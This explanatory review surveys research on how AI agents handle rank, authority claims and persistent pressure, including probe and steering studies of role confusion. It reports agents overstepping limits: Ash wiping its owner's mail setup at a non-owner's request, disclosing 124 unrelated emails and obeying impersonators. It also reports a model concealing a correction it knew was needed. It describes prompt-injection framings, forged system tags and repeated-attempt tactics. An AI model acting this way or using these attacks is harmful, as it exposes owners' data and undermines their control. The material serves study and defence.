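compliance = 1 − average of (Σ w·v / Σ w)

An agent can score 50% by breaking, in every episode, rules that carry half the total weight, or by breaking every rule in half of the episodes and none in the rest. Both patterns would be serious, but they need different remedies.

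Many of these rules come from legislation such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which a chief executive can't waive. Helen does run her hospital, and may well be entitled to instruct an agent there, but she can't authorize it to export patients' records illegally. A senior manager may, however, have the power to grant exceptions to company policies, so an agent needs to know which rules the manager can relax and whether the manager has done so.

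The software around the model also made a large difference. When GPT-4o faced combined authority and urgency, compliance was 72.1% in ReAct, a single-agent setup that alternates reasoning with action, and 38.5% in AutoGen, where a coordinator divides the work among several agents. That gap of almost 34 points is nearly as large as the drop that authority alone caused in GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents given one small part of a job lose sight of the overall policy.

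They also propose that training models to be helpful makes them obedient to hierarchy. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models that differ in this training. The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because it compares a neutral request with one that adds a title, a commanding tone and sometimes permission to break a rule. The same order in the same tone from an intern might have caused much of the fall.

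### Rank as part of a role

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, came closer to changing rank alone. They had models play both sides of conversations between people of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher or a bishop and a priest. In one test, one character made an unsafe request that the other should have refused. The researchers compared conversations in which the requester had higher status with those in which the requester had lower status.

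Six models complied with harmful requests from higher-status characters only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often than with those from lower-status characters. GPT-5 complied with 7.4% of requests from higher-status characters and 5.2% from lower-status ones. The gaps did not grow over the conversation, and GPT-5's was 2.2 points at the fifth turn and 2.1 at the fifteenth. In a separate persuasion test, higher status raised the success rate by 1.6 to 6.4 points.

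These figures also do not isolate the effect of the requester's rank, because the researchers changed the status of both characters when they reversed the roles. The responder might have refused more often because it was playing a principal rather than because a teacher was asking. The researchers also gave the ranks in the role descriptions as facts of the fictional setting, so the models did not have to decide whether a claim of rank was true.

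### Why the effects differ so much

Authority lowered GPT-5's rule compliance by almost 59 points in MAC-Bench, but higher status raised its harmful compliance by only about 2 points in the role-play. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar contrast, with a 58.5-point drop in MAC-Bench and a 2.1-point rise in the role-play. The model versions may differ and the two scales measure different things, but it is unlikely that one study just used more obedient models. The tests also differed in how the model learned of the rank and what it had to decide.

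| Study | How the model learned of the rank | What the model had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | A user attributed instructions to other people | Which format to use | Clear effect in four of nine comparisons |
| Barkett | The system prompt assigned it | Whether to revise a rating | 35-point asymmetry |
| Zhao and colleagues | It was part of the pressure added to a task | Whether to keep rules in the system prompt | 48.8-point average fall in compliance |
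| Vijjini and colleagues | Role descriptions assigned it | Whether to refuse an unsafe request | 2.0 to 3.7 points more compliance |

A claim of rank may have a larger effect when the model interprets it as an instruction about whom to follow than when it only describes a person. Barkett's results fit this hypothesis, since credentials alone produced an asymmetry of 6 points, while an explicit order of precedence produced one of 35. The results of Zhao and colleagues and of Vijjini and colleagues also fit, since orders from executives to bypass a rule had large effects, while a superior position in a role-play had small ones.

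*Control Illusion* provides further support from another experiment, in which Geng and colleagues explicitly marked the instructions and added guidance about which had priority. GPT-4o-mini then obeyed the priority instruction 80.7% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.7% and Qwen 53.7%. The rates had been 56.2%, 26.6% and 34.2% when an instruction was attributed to a chief executive. Without the markings, the guidance produced rates of only 40.2%, 45.0% and 19.1%, so the models apparently needed to see clearly which instruction it referred to.

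But the majority cue counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. A survey majority holds no office and gives the model no orders, yet Claude followed the instruction linked to it in 53.2% of responses, twice as often as the one linked to the chief executive. Information about other people can influence a model even when nothing states which instruction takes precedence, although the cue's uneven wording may explain part of the difference.

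Barkett's comparison has a similar weakness. The main experiment added a rule of precedence, but it also described a junior trainee and a senior expert who led a team. Office, expertise and precedence all favored the senior expert, so any of them could have contributed to the larger effect.

The difference may instead come from the type of rule. Developers train models to refuse many unsafe requests from anyone, so a principal's status may matter little for those requests. Audit logs and approval steps look more like company procedures, which people sometimes get permission to skip. A model might therefore let an executive override a rule only if the rule seems to be the company's own. The published comparisons can't separate the effect of the rule type from that of the claim's wording, because both changed between studies.

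An experiment could separate the effect of a sender's rank from the effect of claiming that the sender's orders override the agent's rules. The agent would receive the same forbidden request in four versions, from either an intern or a chief executive, with or without that claim. The percentages below are invented rates of rule-breaking.

| Sender | No claim of precedence | Claim of precedence |
|---|---|---|
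| Intern | 5% | 40% |
| Chief executive | 8% | 55% |

With these numbers, rank alone adds 3 percentage points and the claim of precedence alone adds 35. If the two effects were independent, together they would add 38 points, but they add 50. The other 12 points come from the combination, which would mean that a claim of precedence has more effect on the agent when it comes from a chief executive. If the intern's claim worked just as well, the title would have no effect, and defences that focus on titles would not address the problem. Repeating the experiment with a safety refusal instead of a company procedure would test the rival explanation.

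The experiment should also vary who grants precedence. If Marta writes in the agent's instructions that Helen may cancel rehearsals, the agent should cancel one when Helen asks. If Helen writes the same sentence in the group chat, the agent should leave the calendar unchanged and ask Marta. An agent that cancels in both cases is acting on the sentence without considering whether its writer has the power to grant that permission.

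## Repetition and escalating pressure

After an agent refuses a request, whoever made it can ask again in several ways, and a defence against one may not work against another.

Suppose Owen wants the choir's agent to move Thursday's rehearsal, but only Marta may have it moved. He could make the same request in a new session every morning until, by chance, the agent makes a mistake and agrees. He could stay in one conversation and complain until what has built up in the context window makes the agent give way. Or he could use the reasons the agent gives for each refusal to revise his request and get round them. Persistent people usually mix these methods, so it is often hard to tell afterwards which one worked.

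### Fresh attempts

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an agent may refuse a request in one session and grant it in the next. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Owen would have a better than even chance after 14 mornings and a 95% chance after 59. If Marta halved the agent's failure rate to 2.5%, his chance over 20 attempts would fall to about 40%, but he could get back to 64% by trying 40 times.

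The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. An average failure rate of 5% could also mean that the agent always grants one request in 20 and never grants the other 19. If Owen doesn't know which kind of request he has, he has a 5% chance on the first morning and gains nothing by repeating it. A test that tries many requests once each can't distinguish these two agents, so testers also need to repeat the same request.

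### What the conversation adds

Attempts within one conversation are not independent, because each leaves messages in the context window. Let p₁ be the probability that the agent gives way at the first attempt, p₂ the probability that it gives way at the second after refusing the first, and so on. The probability that it gives way at some point is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose Owen's first attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. If that chance stays the same after each refusal, he has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If each refusal raises the chance for the next attempt by one percentage point, the total is about 96%. If each refusal halves it, he has only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding, however long he continues.

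An agent's conversation history may make it more or less likely to give in to repeated pressure. In the experiment by Boots, a reminder of an earlier agreement more than doubled the rate at which AI agents asked for unauthorized actions, so an agent may concede more easily when an earlier concession is still in its context window. But Ash rejected the false "Chris" in a channel that still contained its own warnings about the account, and obeyed in a new channel without them. Starting a new session may therefore make an agent more likely to obey someone it distrusts, but less likely to obey someone to whom it has just apologized.

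Rewording a request also makes later attempts more likely to succeed, even in a fresh session, because the requester has learned from the earlier ones. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed the email that contained it. In another February case, a non-owner planted rules for Ash and reworded them after each refusal until it complied.

### Ash and the researcher it had named

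The longest escalation in the February study began with a real mistake. Ash had posted on Discord and Moltbook about its first week of emailing people, and had named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, told it in a public channel that he was extremely upset. Ash apologized and offered to redact his name or remove the list. According to Shapira and colleagues, Alex dismissed this offer and then treated each further concession as insufficient.

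| What Alex demanded | What Ash did |
|---|---|
| To see the full document | Provided it |
| Deletion of all researchers' names from its memory | Removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its long-term notes and daily logs |
| To inspect the long-term memory file | Refused to show the whole file, but offered a record of what it had removed |
| Deletion of the whole file | Offered to do it, then refused because the demand was disproportionate |
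| That it leave the server | Agreed |

Ash could not carry out the last promise, because only a server administrator could remove Ash. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet kept answering when someone new wrote to it. On the study's website, Shapira and colleagues describe the case as compliance after "12+ principled refusals", but this does not match their write-up, where the dozen or so statements are Ash's announcements that it would stop talking. The demands Ash refused were for its memory file.

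Alex had a fair claim to some remedy, because an agent that has published someone's name without consent should remove it when that person objects, even if that person has no authority over it. His complaint gave him a much weaker claim over the other researchers' details, and no say in whether Ash could keep serving everyone else on the server. The original mistake justified the first concession, but Ash had no way of deciding when it had done enough.

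Ash's attempts to make amends also gave Alex new things to complain about. When Ash offered to delete the memory file and then withdrew the offer, Alex accused it of lying again. A second researcher found that Ash could still identify Alex after it had said the record was gone.

Judging by its behaviour, Ash mostly did not come to see Alex as the person in charge. It refused to delete its memory file even when Alex made that the condition of his forgiveness, and it kept refusing when another agent argued that losing the file would not end its identity. When Chris, its owner, told it to stay, it immediately dropped its promise to leave. But it did let Alex decide whether its amends were sufficient. Since he never accepted them, he could use this to influence matters that had little to do with his name.

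### A secret and a disabled mail client

Natalie, another non-owner, asked Ash to keep secret a fictional password that she sent by email. Ash agreed, within limits, but then announced in a public Discord channel that it would reply silently by email. This revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was.

Natalie asked Ash to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for deleting messages. It suggested partial solutions, and she kept pressing. While looking for other tools, Ash found that it could reset its whole local email setup, and Natalie asked it to do so. Ash kept looking, then presented the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved, and when Ash asked her to confirm, she approved again. Ash then wiped the setup.

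The reset cut Ash off from its mail but did not delete the secret. Chris could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall Ash's mail software by hand. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have just asked Natalie to change the password.

This episode also began with a mistake by the agent, but Natalie insisted only on the goal, and Ash itself came up with the destructive solution. An owner who worries about persistence should therefore watch for more than harmful orders, because an agent pressed to meet a harmless-sounding goal can propose something drastic once its milder ideas have failed.

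Ash also asked the wrong person for confirmation. Chris would lose his agent's email in the reset, but Ash checked with Natalie, just as the choir's agent asks Owen to approve calendar changes. This is better evidence of misplaced authority than anything in the quarrel with Alex, although it covers only one action.

Another possible explanation is that Ash misjudged the consequences of deleting the email application rather than who could authorize it. Shapira and colleagues say that Ash failed to realize the deletion would also affect its owner, Chris. If so, it may have asked Natalie because the secret was hers, without registering that the mail setup was Chris's. An objection from Chris before the second approval would have helped to show which explanation was right, but he learned of the reset only afterwards.

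### Blame, urgency and 124 emails

On 6 February, shortly after midnight, Aditya complained that Ash kept telling him his emails had arrived empty. Ash's mail connection really was unreliable. For about 40 minutes, Aditya accused Ash of shifting the blame and ignoring his privacy, and said he had lost faith in it. Ash apologized several times and eventually found his messages.

When Ash and Aditya met in a private channel about eight hours later, Ash had forgotten the exchange. The new session had cleared the earlier pressure from its context window. Aditya restored it by supplying a copy of the exchange, and Ash apologized for its mistakes again. Restoring the exchange may have helped Aditya, whereas the man posing as Chris benefited because Ash could not see the earlier conversation.

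He then said he was running late because of the failure and asked which messages Ash had. At first Ash listed only his own four emails, which was about right. When he mentioned his colleagues' emails, Ash offered to search for them if he supplied names or addresses. Instead he asked for everything since the previous day, and Ash returned a file of 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. After he complained about time again, Ash also gave him the contents of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

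Nothing in the exchange suggests that Ash took Aditya for its owner or asked him to approve anything. Ash complied with a request and wrote as if making up for poor service. The pressure may not have been necessary, since Doug and Mira had disclosed potentially private emails to Natalie although they owed her no apology.

On the website, Shapira and colleagues conclude that a person who speaks with enough confidence, context or persistence can shift an agent's understanding of who is in charge. They cite the email episode, the quarrel with Alex and the two cases in which someone posed as Chris. The impersonations changed whom Ash took for its owner, but they relied on a false name. In the email episode and the quarrel, people mainly used persistence, and Ash mostly changed what it was willing to do for them. The mail reset supports the conclusion better, though they do not cite it for this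 claim.

### Persistence that failed

The February study also contains long runs of refusals. A participant called Sam tried to get Ash to publish a message with disguised instructions that would have made other agents hand over identifying details and spread a false alarm. Ash decoded the instructions and refused. It also refused when Sam put similar instructions in an image and when he typed what looked like configuration commands. Sam then tried tags that imitated a system's own markers and asked for restricted technical advice. Ash rejected more than 14 variations, noting that a tag typed into a message confers no authority.

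Those 14 refusals can't establish that Ash's failure rate is very low. The attempts probably weren't independent, since Ash could see its earlier refusals. But if they had been, a 5% chance of success per attempt would still produce 14 refusals in a row about half the time, and a 19% chance would do so about once in 20. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attempt does not show that an attack is impossible.

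Natalie also asked Ash to send an email with a forged sender address, flattering it and presenting the request as a test of its technical ability. Ash refused. It kept refusing after she and others explained that this was an experiment, that nobody would be hurt and that the exercise was allowed.

Aditya's attempt to get Jarvis to change a bank account number tested more directly whether one concession leads to another. Jarvis had disclosed the email containing the number a day earlier. Aditya argued that because Jarvis could reach the mail server's files, its designers must have meant it to use them for corrections. Jarvis kept to the normal mail interface, and its earlier disclosure did not make it willing to alter the record. However, the agents' memory was unreliable, and it is unclear from the write-up how much of the previous day's exchange Jarvis could still read.

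### How often models change their answers

Controlled studies of persistence mostly concern arguments about facts. Suppose Owen keeps insisting until the choir's agent says that Thursday's rehearsal starts at eight. The agent has changed its answer, and it would also change whom it obeys if it then cancelled the rehearsal for him against Marta's instructions. These experiments measure only changes of answer, but unlike the February study, they count many conversations under the same conditions.

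In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a sincere but mistaken user who disputed another model's answers for up to 25 turns. The simulated user read each reply and responded with a new one-sentence argument. The model that played the user also separately judged each reply, on a scale from 4 (firmly holding the correct position) to 0 (asserting the false claim as a general truth). A score of 0 counted as a collapse and ended the conversation. The test used 100 questions with a false assumption and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype.

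The four commercial models had collapsed on 25% to 51% of the questions with false assumptions by turn 5, and on 65% to 97% by turn 25. On the stereotypes, the range rose from 0–41% to 20–62%. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on the stereotypes in a five-turn test, but it had collapsed on 20 of the 100 by the end.

Tang and colleagues emphasize that collapse rates rise with the length of the conversation. But these rates are cumulative, so they can never fall, and they would rise even if the chance of collapse were the same at every turn. Whether pressure builds depends on the collapse rate at each turn among conversations in which the model has not yet collapsed. The table shows this rate for the questions with false assumptions, calculated from the published rates. It excludes conversations in which the model's first answer was already wrong.

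| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

Gemini became much more likely to collapse after turn 5. The first column covers four challenges and the second covers five, but an extra challenge would raise the first column's 48% to only about 56%, so pressure does seem to have built up. Gemini's last figures mean little, because only four of its conversations had survived to turn 16. Claude's surviving conversations became steadily less likely to collapse. Claude may have become more resistant to pressure, or it may have abandoned the answers it held least firmly early on, leaving only the firmer ones.

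Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in the tests and judged the replies, including its own, which may have biased its results. A human who checked 100 replies agreed with its verdicts on 88% of them.

Tang and colleagues also compared adaptive pressure with a fixed script, using DeepSeek and the questions with false assumptions. By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user and 20% of those with the script. The adaptive user also had more arguments to choose from. When the researchers limited that user to the script's four general strategies, the rate was 33%. So perhaps 13 of the 30 percentage points came from responding to the model's replies, and the other 17 from the wider choice of arguments. With 100 questions, the 13-point difference is only a rough estimate.

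Other studies disagree about whether repetition makes models less reliable. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that models become less independent as a conversation continues, and suggests that each biased message shifts the answer a little further towards the user's view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models only on multiple-choice questions whose answers they demonstrably knew. In all three, opinions repeated over several rounds overturned more answers than an opinion given once.

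*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often the reasoning of five models that handle both images and text gave way to the user, and found that for some of them the rate was lower over several turns of pressure than after one. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's average rate fell from 37.13% after a single turn to 10.85% over several, while Mistral-Small-4's fell only from 61.40% to 56.73%. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in the first turn but worse when repeated, so a claim of expertise may be most effective in the first message.

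Tang and colleagues could not measure how often models recover from a collapse, because they ended each conversation at the first one. They did find many partial concessions in conversations that never reached collapse. On the questions with false assumptions, Claude held out to the end in 26 conversations, but its position weakened markedly at some point in all of them. The same happened in 31 of the 35 conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra held out. Tang and colleagues report that the models that resisted better were also more likely to return to the correct position after a partial concession.

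A changed answer can also be an improvement. In the arithmetic tests of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another changed its answer without recalculating. The models' ranking by how often they gave in to a user who disputed their answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user merely stated an opinion. Resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore a poor guide to resistance to the other, and probably a worse guide to whether a model will keep obeying its owner.

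### Does training to be helpful cause it?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Alex succeeded because of the model's post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They hypothesize that this training leads the model to prioritize helpfulness and people who express distress. If so, Ash would respond to continued distress by offering more, without ever judging that it had offered enough.

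The long runs of refusals complicate this explanation. Ash and Jarvis both ran on Kimi K2.5, so the concessions and the refusals came from the same post-trained model. On 5 February, the day its quarrel with Alex began, Ash refused to forge an email. A general disposition to help can't by itself explain why Ash refused Natalie but conceded to Alex.

But the hypothesis also mentions distress, and these cases don't contradict that part. Natalie flattered Ash, Sam claimed special privileges and Aditya gave Jarvis technical arguments, but none of them claimed that the agent had hurt them. Their requests also looked more obviously wrong. Forging an address or altering a bank record resembles the misconduct that developers train models to refuse, whereas deleting personal details looks like protecting someone's privacy. Either difference could explain the outcomes.

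Evidence from Tang and colleagues suggests that a user's distress helps to weaken a model's position. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of appeals to logic and 21.6% of plain disagreements. When the simulated user said that the correction was hurtful, the position weakened 80% of the time on the questions with false assumptions and 64% of the time on the stereotypes. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when a model was already wavering. Assigning the tactics at random would rule this out.

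They also found that models defended facts less firmly than they rejected stereotypes. They suggest this is because developers train models to refuse to endorse stereotypes, but not to defend a correct fact against a user who keeps disputing it. That explanation would also fit the February refusals, since post-training may teach agents to refuse recognizable misconduct but not to resist a complaint that sounds reasonable.

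The direct test is to change the training and keep the pressure the same. Tang and colleagues tested an open model, Olmo-3-7B, before and after post-training, but the earlier version often just repeated one fixed reply, so its low collapse rate on the stereotypes isn't evidence that it resisted pressure. They cite a more useful experiment from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic...* (2025), in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained for warmth became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed emotion. That is good evidence that such training can change a model's answers, but nobody has yet shown in the same way that it makes an agent hand over its owner's files.

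The models' written reasoning also suggests that many concessions were attempts to please. When Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning behind a collapse, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and question type. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

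## How a model works out who is speaking

An agent that obeys the wrong person may have misidentified the source of a message, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. But when a model's weights are openly available, researchers can examine the computation that turns the message into a reply.

### Reading a property from a model's activations

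A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations, which depend on the token and the text before it. Later layers use these activations to produce the reply, but there are no labels showing what the numbers represent.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts one property from the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a token comes from a user's message or from a tool's output. They run the model on texts whose source they know, record each token's activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and look for weights w₁, w₂ and so on and a constant b that make

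score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

high for user tokens and low for tool tokens. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. In an invented example with only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1 give a score of 1.5, or an 82% probability that the token belongs to the user.

The researchers then try the probe on new texts. If it works, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the property, but the model may not use it. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, warns that a successful probe can rely on something correlated with the property that the model does not use.

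In ordinary chat logs, text under the user tag is mostly questions and requests, so a probe trained on those logs could learn to recognise questions and ignore the effect of the tag.

### Identical text under five role tags

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, designed their probes to avoid this problem. They put passages of ordinary web text under each of five role tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. This produced about 1,250 sequences for each model. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probes could learn only how the tags changed the activations. The researchers call the probability that a probe assigns to the user role "Userness" and name the other scores the same way.

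The researchers first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, using a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the probes identified the speakers well. When the researchers put the whole conversation under the user tag, the assistant's answers still scored 92% as assistant text and 1% as user text. Removing every tag also made little difference. The probes had been trained only on tags, but they were responding to the way the text was written.

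A command hidden in a web page reaches an agent as tool output, so the important conflict for an agent is between text that reads like a user's message and a tag that marks it as tool output. Ye and colleagues measured this conflict in four models, using people's messages from 200 real conversations.

| Model | Userness under the user tag | Userness under the tool tag | Toolness under the tool tag |
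|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points in the third column. It would have fallen to nearly zero if the probes had followed the tag.

The results show that style and tags have overlapping effects on the activations, and that style has the larger effect on what the probes measure. Ye and colleagues conclude that, to the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one. This slightly overstates the result, because the tag did change the scores. Two texts with the same Userness may also differ in ways that the model can use but this probe can't detect.

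Position had a similar effect on system text in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5%. If other models behave this way, a line naming the owner deep inside a long system prompt may register only weakly as system text. A good test would use agents like those in the February study, whose harness adds the files containing the owner's details after its opening text.

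A behavioural experiment also suggests that the system tag is weaker than its rank implies. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weights models conflicting instructions and varied how each instruction arrived but not its wording. When the task was to choose a tool or a file location, the models followed an operator's policy at the start of the input less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in a user message with a plain-text label. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with or without extended reasoning.

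### From a misread role to obedience

A high Userness score matters for security only if the model is also more likely to obey the text. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send a file of simulated credentials to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 framings. Some framings attributed the command to the user, others to a tool or to the assistant, and some gave no source. The researchers measured the Userness of the command only, not of the surrounding text.

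Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Of all the framings, 24% attributed the command to the user, and these made up the entire top 5% by Userness. A plain claim that the command came from the user, which anyone can type, moved the model's activations towards those that the real user tag produces. The paper also reports that forged reasoning can make models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

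Framings that name the user might just be better attacks for some other reason. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that took the claimed source into account:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the framing names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

Userness runs from 0 to 1 here, so a rise of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. At the same Userness, the odds are 2.3 times as high when the framing names the user as when it names the assistant. Userness therefore predicts success among framings that claim the same source, but it doesn't account for the whole effect of which source is claimed.

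The researchers chose framings at random, so the framings very probably caused the differences in success. Whether they did so by raising Userness is less certain, because a framing could also make a command look more urgent or relevant, and either change could raise both Userness and obedience.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They scored how closely planted text resembled system text and compared the scores with those of 1,000 harmless inputs. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC on Qwen was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones, and on Gemma it was 0.802 and 0.757.

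The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that presented the command as more authoritative, which may have raised the successful group's scores. But this rewording is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gap was larger on Qwen, where replacements made up only 53 of the 800 successes, than on Gemma, where they made up 234 of 569.

By contrast, two other methods in the same comparison, which look for signs that an attack is present, detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant attack is easy for a model to recognize and reject.

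### What happens when researchers change the activations

Steering tests cause and effect more directly. Researchers choose a list of numbers v, called a steering vector, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. If a vector that represents "this is an instruction" makes the model more obedient, and a random vector of the same length doesn't, the direction of v probably affects obedience.

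In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can detect with what an edit can change. They kept a command's wording fixed and varied whether the user asked the model to carry it out or summarise it. Their probes told the two cases apart with an AUROC of about 0.92 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when quotation marks were a misleading clue. A classifier that used only visible features, such as length and punctuation, scored about 0.51. These models' activations therefore differ between an instruction and the same words presented as material to summarise.

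The researchers then used the difference between the average activations for instructions and for data as a "role direction". In AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in multi-step tasks, the activations' position along this direction distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of up to 0.835. But moving the activations back along it hardly helped. On tasks involving the chat service Slack, the attack success rate stayed close to its original 34.6% for Qwen and fell only from 32.5% to 31.6% for Llama. A different direction, calculated from successful and failed attacks on similar tasks, lowered the rates to 21.2% and 19.5%.

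A direction can thus predict whether an attack will succeed without providing a good way to prevent it. But in a simpler set of Qwen tests, editing along the role direction reduced attack success from 46% to 26%, so the effect depends on the setting. Yu and colleagues also studied a different distinction from Userness, in smaller and older models. Their results don't refute Ye and colleagues' explanation, but they show why the rise from 2% to 70% can't establish the cause by itself.

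### System prompts and majorities

In *Control Illusion*, models sometimes followed a majority or a chief executive more readily than a system prompt. In *Who is In Charge?*, Siqi Zeng looked for an explanation inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She expanded the *Control Illusion* benchmark to 120,000 prompts, keeping its system/user conflicts and its social ones.

Zeng trained probes on the model's activations just before the reply to predict which instruction, if any, the reply would satisfy. The probes did well for every type of conflict, scoring above 0.89 on a version of the same measure, and most of the improvement came by about the tenth layer.

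She then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. The probes for the three kinds of social conflict had similar weights, but their similarity to the system/user weights was close to zero or slightly negative. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model represents the two kinds of authority separately.

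Prompt layout may explain part of the separation, since only the social conflicts put both instructions in one message. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, the first of two conflicting lines was followed 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The probes could therefore have picked up differences in layout as well as authority.

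Zeng also estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system/user prompts and 16.4% of majority prompts, which she treats as a sign that the model detected a conflict. In those cases, the system prompt had the larger influence 10.9% of the time and the majority 71.7%. (The paper's caption calls the last two figures shares of all prompts, which is arithmetically impossible.) Social conflicts therefore led to a more consistent result, at least at the first token. But an instruction can have the larger influence without the reply obeying it.

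Zeng tried to transfer the majority's influence to the system prompt by steering the model. The steering vector was the average activations for majority conflicts minus the average for system/user conflicts, and Zeng added it to the model's activations while the model answered new system/user prompts. If the vector had represented deference to the higher authority, the model should have obeyed the system prompt more often.

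The vector had much the same effect whether the demand came from the system prompt or the user. In one test, the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user wanted it fewer than twice. With strong steering, the model used it 20 times, which met the system prompt's demand. When Zeng swapped the demands, the model used it 339 times, mostly by repeating a meaningless phrase.

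Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role. The vector may instead have damaged the writing in ways that sometimes happened to satisfy an instruction. The evidence comes from a few examples, the text became incoherent at high strengths, and a random vector also shortened some answers. The experiment gives little reason to think that a developer can strengthen a system prompt by using the model's response to majorities.

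### Two people under one tag

These findings are hard to extend to authority in a group chat. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the interfaces they tested had no separate role for each person, so they had to put everyone's messages under a single user role and add the speakers' names as text. Even a perfect role probe would therefore assign high Userness to both Marta's order and Owen's.

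Role confusion therefore can't explain why Ash obeyed the false Chris. The attacker was a user, and the real Chris would have been one too. Ash was wrong about which user was writing, and the role probes don't measure that.

The explanation fits Pinchy, the email agent, better. Email usually reaches an agent through a tool, so Pinchy may have mistaken the false team lead's request for a user's instruction despite its tag. But even if Pinchy had identified the source correctly, it would still have had to decide whether a team lead was allowed to have the credentials.

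It is hard to tell from Ash's refusals of Sam's imitation system tags whether Ash perceived who wrote them. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such a refusal: the model may register the true source of the text, or it may recognise a familiar type of attack. Ash's explanation that a typed tag carries no authority doesn't settle which reason applies, because a model can learn to give that explanation along with the refusal. Researchers could investigate this with probes, since the model behind Ash has open weights.

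The table separates what these studies measured from what an explanation of authority would have to add.

| Step in the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Role tags leave a trace in the activations | Measured in four models |
| User-style text leaves much the same trace under a tool tag | Measured in the same four models |
| Planted commands with higher Userness succeed more often | Measured in gpt-oss-20b |
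| The trace causes the obedience | Inferred, with mixed results from edits along a related direction |
| An owner and a stranger leave different traces under the same user tag | Not measured in these studies |
| A stranger who writes like the owner leaves the owner's trace | Inferred by analogy |

Researchers could test the last two steps by adapting the method of Ye and colleagues. The system prompt would give Marta's account number, and identical messages would then arrive under the user tag from either her account or Owen's. Marta's number would have to change from one prompt to the next, because a probe that memorised it wouldn't show whether the model had compared two numbers. The researchers would then send messages in Marta's usual style from Owen's account. If the probe identified the sender as Marta, style would be overriding identity as it overrides role tags.

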